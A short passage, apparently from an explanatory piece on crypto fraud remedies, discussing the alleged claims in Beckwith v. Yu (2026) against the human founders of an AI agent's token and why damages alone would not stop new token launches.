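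New tokens from the same people are another bad sign. *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a proposed class action over an AI agent called Zerebro, alleges that its two founders secretly controlled the wallets that traded its token and publicly blamed each other when the price collapsed. It also alleges that one of them, Jeffy Yu, staged his own death, reappeared and kept launching crypto projects. The plaintiff's lawyers knew Yu's name but not which state he lived in. These are one side's claims, based largely on blockchain records and public statements. If the claims are true, the lawyers had identified the founders but had not restrained them, and a claim for damages would not stop the next launch. The lawyers would need an injunction covering new tokens as well as the old one. Meanwhile, the platforms could suspend any account promoting the new tokens.
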